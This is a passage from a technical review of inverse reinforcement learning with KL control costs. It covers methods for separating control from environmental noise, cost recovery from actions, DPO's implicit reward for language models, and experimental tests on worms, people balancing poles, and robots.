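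The error leads to wrong predictions when conditions change. If the actions became perfectly reliable, the agent with a gap of 2 would arrive on the left 88% of the time. The LMDP observer already assumes the agent has full control, so they would still predict 77%.

### What free choice would require

Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, consider systems in which noise adds to the agent's input. They prove that an agent could achieve the LMDP's optimal transitions if it knew the value of the noise before choosing its input, which real agents do not. At the fork, an agent that knew an attempt was about to misfire could try for the opposite side. It could then reach either side for certain, and so choose between them with any probabilities it liked.

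With Gaussian noise, an ordinary agent can move the average next position but cannot change the spread around it. As described earlier, this restriction stops mattering in a diffusion as the time steps become short. Ito and Kashima point out that no such argument covers a system that actually moves in discrete steps.

The log transition ratio can reveal when an agent that acts through noisy actions does not fit an LMDP. If control shifts the mean of the next position x' by δ(x) and leaves the variance at σ², the log ratio is linear in x', with slope δ(x)/σ². An LMDP would require this slope to be the same from every starting position x. Most controllers push harder when they are further from their target, so their slopes differ and no state cost can explain their behaviour exactly.

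### Separating control from nature

Todorov acknowledged in 2009 that the LMDP cannot represent disturbances outside the agent's control. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, illustrate the problem by adding wind and rain to Todorov's example of a car on a hill, in which case the LMDP's solution would have the driver change the weather.

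Their repair splits the state into a part s that the agent controls and a part n that nature controls. The transition probabilities are then a product,

u(x'|x) = r(s'|x) w(n'|x)

and the agent can choose only r. Nature's probabilities w are the same with and without control, so they cancel in the log ratio, and the control cost reduces to the KL divergence between r and its passive version r₀. The optimal choice is

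r*(s'|x) ∝ r₀(s'|x) exp( −E[v(s',n')|x] )

where the average is over what nature does next. The fork fits this form if s records the side the agent tried for and n records whether the attempt misfired.

In an LMDP the agent averages z over the passive dynamics, but with this repair it must average v over nature's moves before taking the exponential, so the Bellman equation is no longer linear in z. Instead of solving a linear equation, Bušić and Meyn start with a weight of zero on the state cost, where the optimal behaviour is the passive dynamics, and increase the weight continuously. A differential equation describes how the values change as the weight increases, so a single run gives the solution for a whole range of weights.

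Bušić and Meyn tried this on a simulated drone that has to reach one corner of a 15-by-15 grid. The wind has five possible patterns and changes with probability 0.05 at each step. Combining the drone's positions with the wind patterns gives 1,125 states. Computing the optimal policies for the whole range of weights took less than an hour on a standard laptop. Near the target, the drone steers towards it. Far away, it uses little control, and they think it is most likely waiting for a wind that will carry it in the right direction.

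An observer who treated this drone as an LMDP agent would wrongly infer that its cost-to-go doesn't depend on the wind. This is because the wind's probabilities cancel, so the log transition ratio is the same whichever wind comes next. But the cost-to-go does depend on the wind, since the drone waits for a favourable one. The observer could discover the mistake by comparing flights that start under different winds, because the drone's preference between two neighbouring squares changes with the current wind.

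Even with the corrected model, an observer can't infer some costs from behaviour. Suppose a sailor's trip never ends and nothing the sailor does affects the weather. A cost that depends only on the weather then adds the same amount to every plan, so the observer can't tell whether the sailor minds the rain. If the sailor can end the trip by going into harbour, the observer can learn this, because going in early avoids the remaining rain.

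### Recovering costs from states and inputs

To separate the agent's control from the randomness of its environment, an observer needs a record of what the agent tried to do as well as what happened. In *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023) assume that the observer has this record and show that inferring the cost can then remain a convex problem.

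Their agent chooses a random policy over inputs, such as torques or speeds. It pays a state cost plus a KL divergence from a reference, which specifies both a policy π₀ and a way for the system to respond, p₀(x'|x,a). The optimal policy is

π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) exp( −KL( p(·|x,a) || p₀(·|x,a) ) − E[v(x')|x,a] )

The KL term penalises inputs that make the real system respond differently from the reference system. If the two systems respond identically, the term is zero and the formula reduces to the one used for the fork.

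The observer fits v by maximum likelihood with known features, as in OptV, and the problem is convex for the same reason. But the sum is over the inputs the agent could have chosen instead of over next states, and each feature is replaced by its expected value after an input. The observer therefore needs to know how the system responds to each input, which Garrabe and colleagues estimate from separate recordings with random inputs.

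The method generally estimates a separate v for each time step. When the agent looks only one step ahead and its cost doesn't change, v is the state cost itself. Garrabe and colleagues used this simpler version in their experiments.

They compared it with two maximum entropy methods on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. Each method received about 300 state–input pairs, and they ran ten experiments. To measure the error, they normalised the true and inferred costs and calculated the KL divergence between them:

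| Method | Average time | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabe and colleagues | 40 seconds | 0.0016 |
| Maximum causal entropy with an infinite horizon | 25 minutes | 0.0047 |
| MaxEnt with value iteration | 28 minutes | 0.124 |

The original MaxEnt algorithm was impractical, since a single backward pass would have taken 37.5 billion iterations. The difference in speed is convincing because both competing methods have to solve forward problems. The difference in accuracy is less convincing because the pendulum followed Garrabe and colleagues' own one-step policy, whereas the competing methods assume an agent that plans far ahead.

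Another of their pendulum results shows that successful control can be weak evidence that an inferred cost is correct. The true cost was the squared angle plus 0.01 times the squared speed. With the absolute angle and absolute speed as features, the method inferred a cost of 6.09 times the angle plus 4.48 times the speed. At the largest angle and speed in the model, speed accounts for about 2% of the true cost but 54% of the inferred one. A controller that used the inferred cost still kept the pendulum upright.

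Garrabe and colleagues also tested the method on small wheeled robots in an arena of 3 by 2 metres. In an empty arena, they recorded a robot driving to one corner from four starting points, then inferred its cost using squared distances to 15 points as features. A second test added obstacles and used 16 features, and the features near the obstacles and the destination received the largest weights. In both tests, robots that used the inferred cost reached the destination from new starting points, and in the second they also avoided the obstacles. The method therefore works on real hardware, but the recorded robots also followed the policy that it assumes. The tests don't show what cost it would infer from an agent that follows a different policy, such as a person steering with a joystick.

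Inferring a cost can be a convex problem even without a KL cost. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, study an agent that always takes the single best action in a noisy system with known dynamics. Their convex method finds a cost for which the observed actions become optimal as the data grow. But without the graded choices that a KL cost produces, different costs can explain the same actions, as in ordinary decision problems. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that always chooses a = 0 might be minimising a² or a⁴, and they leave the question of a unique cost to later work.

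### The log ratio of actions

Once the observer sees actions, the simplest repair is to move the log ratio from transitions to actions. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

log [ π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ] = v(x) − q(x) − E[v(x')|x,a]

At the fork, the two log ratios differ by 1.6, the difference in expected cost-to-go between the actions. An observer who knows that attempts succeed nine times in ten can divide this by 0.8 to recover the true gap of 2. The difference in log ratios has no upper limit, because an agent with a stronger preference can always choose the worse action less often.

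The right-hand side, called the advantage of the action, equals v(x) − Q(x,a), as in Chen and colleagues' method, where Q(x,a) is the expected total cost of the action. If the cost depends on the action, the relation still holds with ℓ(x,a) in place of q(x).

Economists derived the same relation without assuming a control cost. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each available action gets a random bonus or penalty at every decision, and only the person choosing sees it. A commuter who usually takes the bus may walk one morning because the weather is good. The person always picks the best action, but the choices look random to an observer. If these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probabilities are the same as those of an agent with a KL cost and a uniform baseline.

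Rawat and Rust explain that the two traditions disagree only about what the extra term means. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning interpret it as a direct preference for random behaviour, while economists interpret it as the average value of the shocks that the observer missed. Choice data can't be used to determine which interpretation is right. The difference still matters for welfare, because a commuter benefits from being able to respond to the weather only under the economists' interpretation.

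Hotz and Miller's 1993 method, mentioned earlier, relies on inverting these choice probabilities:

log [ π(a|x) / π(b|x) ] = Q(x,b) − Q(x,a)

This gives only the differences in Q between actions, so economists often assume they know the cost of one action in each state, such as doing nothing. The Bellman equation then gives Q for that action, and the differences give Q for the others. Subtracting the expected later costs from Q leaves the immediate cost of each action.

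### Costs by classification and regression

Recent methods carry out this inversion with standard machine-learning tools. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a method called GenPQR, which starts from an almost trivial solution. If the cost of each action is −log π(a|x), the observed policy is optimal and the cost-to-go is zero everywhere. Every other cost that fits differs from this one by potential-based shaping, so the analyst only has to find the right shaping function:

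1. A classifier learns to predict the agent's action from the state, which gives −log π(a|x).
2. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ and states what the average cost of the actions under μ is at each state. Call this average g(x).
3. Regression solves a linear Bellman equation for C(x,a), the expected total of −log π − g when μ chooses all later actions.
4. The inferred cost is g(x) + C(x,a) − (the average of C at x under μ).

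Using an anchor action is the special case in which μ always chooses that action. Averages are useful when there is no natural anchor or when people rarely choose the anchor. In the paper's experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards better than an earlier method, DeepPQR. DeepPQR learns from observations of the anchor action, and it did worse when those were rare or when there were many actions. The average can also come from separate data, such as records of patients' outcomes under standard care.

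Step 2 requires the analyst to supply the cost of each state, which is what an LMDP observer wants to find out. GenPQR takes the average cost at each state as given and infers how the actions differ in cost. Suppose the process ends on either side of the fork, at a cost of zero on the left and 2 on the right. An analyst who sets the average cost to zero everywhere would conclude that the two sides are equally good and that trying to go right costs 1.6 more than trying to go left. This model fits perfectly, but if the two destinations were swapped, it would predict that the agent keeps trying to go left, whereas the real agent would switch.

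Some questions can be answered without this assumption. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that −log π gives the correct difference in cost between any two policies in the same environment. At the fork, −log π is 0.18 for trying left and 1.78 for trying right, so by this measure always trying left costs 0.80 less on average than choosing at random. The true difference is also 0.80, because the expected cost on arrival is 0.2 for an agent that always tries left and 1 for one that chooses at random.

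Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to calculate confidence intervals for such comparisons when flexible machine-learning models estimate the policy and the dynamics, correcting for the bias that errors in those models would otherwise cause. Their results cover an agent that adapts to having fewer options, such as a doctor who loses access to one treatment. The results require every action to have a probability safely above zero. The simple comparison fails if the dynamics or the discount factor change, because different shaping functions then give different answers.

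### When nobody records the actions

An observer can't calculate the action ratio from a GPS track or a film of an animal. If they know how reliable the actions are, they can still infer the attempts from the arrivals, but the estimates become less precise. With a true gap of 5 and 1,000 visits to the fork, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.3 if the observer sees the attempts and 0.9 if they see only the arrivals. If more than 900 of the arrivals are on the left, which can happen by chance, no finite gap fits best.

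The reliability itself is often unknown. If the agent arrives on the left 76.6% of the time, the observer could draw any of these conclusions:

| Assumed reliability of each action | Implied probability of trying left | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.766 | 1.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.795 | 1.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.832 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.943 | 4.67 |

An agent with a mild preference and good control produces the same arrivals as one with a strong preference and poor control, so the data rule out only reliabilities below 0.766. Dvijotham and Todorov's method of converting ordinary problems into LMDPs has the same difficulty because it also requires the transition probabilities of each action.

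Recording only arrivals loses some information completely. Suppose the agent can either walk or run to the left, with the same chance of getting there. The later costs of these two actions are equal, so their log ratio shows exactly how much more one costs than the other, but a record of arrivals contains nothing about this difference. The computation also becomes harder, because the likelihood of an arrival sums over all the actions that could have caused it, and its negative logarithm is not generally convex.

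### Deterministic actions and language models

The two ratios coincide when each action has one certain outcome and different actions from the same state lead to different states. The probability of a transition is then the probability of the action that causes it, so the earlier sections apply unchanged. Ito and Kashima use this to rebuild the LMDP for continuous systems. All the randomness comes from their agent, and the baseline is the same system with random inputs. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) also combines deterministic transitions with a random policy, and estimates the value function by simulating a reference policy.

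For a linear system with quadratic state costs and Gaussian baseline inputs, Ito and Kashima find that the optimal agent behaves like a standard linear controller with Gaussian noise added. The noise helps reveal the state cost, because a small cost with a noisy baseline can produce the same average behaviour as a large cost with a less noisy one, but with more variation. In their example, a cart balancing a pole has four state variables but only one control force, so it can't reach every nearby state. The method still works because the baseline can reach only the states that the agent can.

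Text generation is a large-scale example of deterministic actions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If a tuned model maximises a reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model, then an answer's reward equals the KL weight times the log ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so the log ratio serves as an implicit reward and no separate reward model is needed.

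In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to single tokens, whose log ratios are advantages. These advantages do not determine a unique reward for each token. Each text can be reached only from the text one token shorter, so the only linked states are those that differ only in their last token. An observer can therefore recover the total reward of a complete answer, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how the reward is divided among its tokens.

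The implicit reward also generalises less well than an explicit one. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with separately trained reward models on new kinds of data. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause and found that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in an answer, so rewording an answer without changing its meaning can change its score. The identity is exact for an optimal model, but a log ratio fitted to a limited set of comparisons may reflect the wording of the answers as well as what people preferred about them.

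## What the methods have found in animals, people and robots

Most of the tests so far used simulated agents with known costs. A worm or a person has no known cost to compare with the inferred one, so researchers have to check the result in other ways. The most convincing check is to predict behaviour in a situation not used in the inference. Predicting more behaviour in the same situation is easier, because an accurate summary of the earlier behaviour would be enough.

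Studies of worms, people and a robot have used these set-ups:

| Behaviour | State | Passive dynamics | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms on a plate with a temperature gradient | Temperature and its rate of change | Persistent crawling with Gaussian noise | OptV with a smoothness penalty |
| People balancing a pole (first analysis) | Pole angle, position of the base, and their speeds | Samples from a random policy | LogReg-IRL |
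| People balancing a pole (second analysis) | The same | Samples from a simulated learner | ERIL with w = 0 |
| People steering a robot to a landmark | Positions and sizes of three landmarks in the camera image | Samples of random steering | Ratio of action probabilities |

### Temperature-seeking in worms

A *C. elegans* worm kept at a constant temperature with plenty of food will move towards that temperature on a plate that is warmer at one end. A worm kept at that temperature without food will avoid it. Yamaguchi and colleagues wanted to know how worms do this when they cannot sense the layout of the plate or their own position. They point out that earlier inverse studies of people, on tasks such as table tennis and arm reaching, left out passive dynamics.

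The researchers kept worms at 20°C, with or without food, then put 80 to 150 at a time on a 14 by 10 centimetre plate and filmed them for an hour. The temperature changed by about 0.45°C per centimetre across the plate and was 17, 20 or 23°C at the centre. The researchers used each worm's track to calculate its temperature, T, and how fast that temperature was changing, D. They included D in the state because heat-sensing AFD neurons respond to it.

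Over a time step h, the passive dynamics described earlier are

T' = T + hD + noise

D' = D + noise

To estimate v, Yamaguchi and colleagues divided the possible values of T and D into a grid and added a penalty to OptV's objective, proportional to the sum of [v(x) − v(y)]² over neighbouring cells x and y. The penalty pulls neighbouring cells towards similar values and keeps the problem convex. On simulated data with a known v, it cut the squared error by 88%. For the real worms, they chose the strength of the penalty and the amount of noise by cross-validation, fitting the model to eight ninths of the data, testing its predictions on the remaining ninth, and repeating this for each ninth.

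For fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. The map of T and D had two bands of high desirability. Along the diagonal band, worms below 20°C favoured rising temperatures and worms above it favoured falling ones, a pattern Yamaguchi and colleagues call directed migration. Along the horizontal band, worms favoured a steady temperature, whatever its value. This isothermal migration matches an older observation that worms on a plate with a circular temperature gradient crawl in circles.

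The diagonal band resembles a standard engineering controller that responds to both the distance from a target and the speed of approach. In an earlier model of the same behaviour, the worm followed a cruder rule, alternating between straight runs and random turns.

Starved worms had the horizontal band but not the diagonal one, and 20°C was less desirable to them than the temperatures around it. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that directed migration comes from learning to associate a temperature with food, while isothermal migration may be innate.

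They also studied worms with a genetic change that kills one type of neuron:

| Worms | Behaviour on the plate | Diagonal band |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, all neurons intact | Gather near 20°C | Present |
| Without ASI neurons | Gather near 20°C | Present |
| Without AWC neurons | Gather near 20°C | Present |
| Without AFD neurons | Move towards the cold | Absent |
| Starved, all neurons intact | Spread out in the colder region | Absent |

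The best evidence that the maps reflect something about how worms actually decide comes from worms without AFD neurons, which respond to D. In these worms, the inferred desirability still depended on temperature but no longer on D.

The other checks mostly test how well the map summarises the recordings. A model with both T and D predicted held-out transitions better than a model with T alone (p = 0.0002). Like the real worms, simulated worms that followed the inferred map gathered around 20°C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25°C. A harder test would be to fit the map to two of the three gradients and predict the worms' movements on the third.

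A model can also predict behaviour well without explaining it. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* notes that a Markov model of an animal's actions is descriptive, because it does not explain why the transition probabilities are what they are. An LMDP does provide a reason, but it assumes that the worms' preference between two next states does not depend on the current one, which might be false. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared one LMDP with another. Comparing an LMDP with an unrestricted table of transition probabilities would have tested this assumption.

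### How the worm results depend on the baseline

Yamaguchi and colleagues tried only one form of passive dynamics, and it could produce a horizontal band by itself. A worm crawling straight up the gradient already has the highest D it can reach at that speed, so any random turn lowers D. For a worm with no preferences, D therefore tends to return towards zero, say at a rate k. An observer who expects D to stay the same on average will attribute this return to control. By the earlier formula for diffusions, the observer infers

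v̂ = kD²/(2σ²)

up to a constant, where σ is the size of the noise in D. This cost-to-go is lowest at D = 0 for every temperature, so a worm that ignores temperature appears to seek a steady one.

The surrogate data provide some protection against this error. Yamaguchi and colleagues made 1,000 artificial datasets by shuffling the recorded temperatures in a way that almost preserved their autocorrelation (how strongly each value depends on earlier ones). The surrogates should therefore show much the same return of D towards zero. Both bands were stronger in the real data than in the surrogates (p < 0.001 for each), so the wrong baseline is unlikely to explain all of the horizontal band. Subtracting the surrogates' average v from the worms' v would give a better idea of how much of the band remains.

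The diagonal band is more reliable because the error above adds the same amount to v at every temperature, so it cannot make rising temperatures appear attractive in the cold and unattractive in the warm. Comparing fed with starved worms also cancels any error in p that the two groups share, although starvation may change how a worm crawls when it has no preference.

The baseline also affects which movements the map describes. Worms alternate between long runs, in which they turn gradually, and brief sharp turns. Most of the data came from runs, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no relation between desirability and the rate of sharp turns. The model therefore explains how worms adjust their course during a run, but not when they end the run with a sharp turn.

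### People balancing a pole

Uchibe and Doya studied seven people who had to swing a pole up and balance it by moving its base left, right, up and down. After some practice, each person did 15 trials with a 73-centimetre pole and 15 with a 29-centimetre pole. A trial ended when the pole had stayed upright for three seconds, or after 40 seconds. The experimenters recorded the angle of the pole, the horizontal and vertical position of its base, and how fast each was changing. They did not record the forces that people applied, so they needed a method that works from state changes alone.

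The first analysis, in the patent *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, left out two people who could not do the task. It assumed that the other five had the same passive dynamics, represented by samples from a random policy. Each dataset contained 300 transitions. Logistic regression, LSCDE and uLSIF gave similar results. The inferred costs for subject 7 were much the same for both poles, but those for subject 5, who did badly with the short pole, differed considerably between the two.

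To check the costs, the inventors solved the forward problem for each one and calculated how probable it made the transitions in held-out data. They report results for two people:

| Held-out data | Cost that predicted them best |
|---|---|
| Subject 4, long pole | Subject 4, long pole |
| Subject 7, long pole | Subject 7, long pole |
| Subject 7, short pole | Subject 7, long pole |

The last row is the most interesting result, because the cost and the behaviour came from different poles. The long-pole cost even did better than the one inferred from subject 7's own short-pole data, perhaps because 300 transitions are few for a state with six variables. But this result comes from only one person, who was also the best performer.

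Uchibe and Doya did the second analysis in 2020, using ERIL and including all seven people, even those who had failed. One set of networks was used for all of them, with extra inputs identifying the person and the pole. The baseline came from a learner practising on a simulated pole. Since the forces were unknown, Uchibe and Doya either set w to zero, as in LogReg-IRL, or trained a separate model to estimate the forces from the movements.

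The version with w = 0 predicted held-out transitions better than three other imitation methods for both poles. One of them, behavioural cloning from observation, estimates the missing actions and copies them without inferring a cost. The comparison therefore suggests that the LMDP's structure helps prediction when data are limited. Estimating the forces worked about as well for the long pole but worse for the short one.

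Subjects 2, 4 and 7 could all balance the long pole, yet their inferred costs differed. Uchibe and Doya also tested whether the policy fitted to one person and pole could predict the data from another. Subject 4's long-pole data were predicted best by that person's long-pole policy and poorly by the short-pole policy. For subject 7, the short-pole policy predicted the long-pole data about as well as the long-pole policy did. Uchibe and Doya conclude that subject 4 used different costs for the two poles and subject 7 used similar ones.

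This second test is weaker evidence about costs than the patent's test, because it compares policies. The short pole falls about 1.6 times as fast as the long one, since the time a pole takes to fall grows with the square root of its length. A person with the same costs for both poles would therefore need different movements to balance them.

Differences in skill could also look like differences in cost. In the earlier example of a fork with unreliable actions, an agent with poor control appeared to have weak preferences. Someone who keeps losing the short pole will likewise appear not to mind much when it falls. Subjects 4 and 5 struggled with the short pole, and their inferred costs changed with the pole, while subject 7 managed both poles and their inferred costs were similar for each. One would expect this pattern if everyone wanted the same thing with both poles but some people could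 not achieve it with the short one. Recording the forces would help separate the two explanations.

The two analyses agree about subject 7 despite using different baselines, which is mildly reassuring. But they also used different estimators and treated the unsuccessful subjects differently, so comparing them does not show how much the baseline alone matters. As with the fed and starved worms, comparisons between people using the same pole are more reliable than any one person's map.

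### A rat before and after training

A random policy is only a stand-in for a person who exerts no control. Uchibe's *確率推論による順・逆強化学習*, a set of slides on forward and inverse reinforcement learning, describes a baseline taken from the subject's own behaviour before learning. Experimenters recorded a rat before and after it learned to press the right lever in response to a tone. The slides illustrate the approach with an estimated reward but do not test it numerically.

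Using the earlier behaviour as p makes sense if the KL cost represents the effort of departing from old habits. It is harder to interpret the result as a change in what the rat wanted, as in the earlier example of placing food in a maze. The rat may have wanted food just as much before training but not known which lever would deliver it, so attributing the whole difference to costs would mistake what it learned for a change in preference.

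### Steering a robot to a landmark

*Forward and Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based on Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Uchibe, 2016) describes a wheeled robot with a camera in an area with red, green and blue landmarks. Experimenters steered it by remote control to the green landmark 100 times, from four starting points, and steered it at random for the baseline. Because the commands to the robot were available, Uchibe estimated the ratio of action probabilities instead of the ratio of transition probabilities.

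The cost was a weighted sum of six features, two for each landmark. One feature was large when the landmark was straight ahead, and the other when it looked big in the image, meaning it was close. The cost-to-go was a weighted sum of 200 Gaussian bumps centred on states from the data.

Uchibe compared logistic regression and LSCDE with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that needs whole trajectories but no model of the environment. All three gave negative weights to the features of the green landmark, so the inferred cost was lowest at the goal. OptV and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which both have to compute normalising constants, failed to produce a good estimate. They also did especially badly with few samples in the article's simulated pendulum test, where they had to estimate the transition probabilities from the data.

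This result shows that the method can find a goal the experimenters already knew. The experiment could not have revealed much else, because every feature described a landmark. The baseline may also have hidden other preferences. If the experimenters avoided collisions even when steering at random, collision avoidance would appear in both datasets and largely cancel out of the ratio.

To test the inferred cost, Uchibe had the robot learn to reach the goal from a fifth starting point that was not in the data. The robot succeeded using the inferred cost alone, and learned faster when the inferred cost-to-go was used as a shaping term. Uchibe later found a similar benefit from inferred values in Atari and Reversi. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning cannot supply this term because it does not estimate the cost-to-go.

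The experimenters measured success by the robot's distance from the goal at the end of each attempt. Many costs with a minimum at the green landmark would pass this test, including some that would take the robot there by routes the experimenters would never choose. Comparing the robot's routes with the experimenters' routes from the same starting point would be more informative.

Uchibe and Doya made that kind of comparison for the robot arm described earlier. They tested each method on a starting pose and a target position that had appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the learner's practice, and calculated the probability that its policy gave to the movements the planning software chose in that test. ERIL's policy came closest to the planner's. Because the test used the whole policy, it cannot show whether the inferred cost alone would have predicted the same movements.
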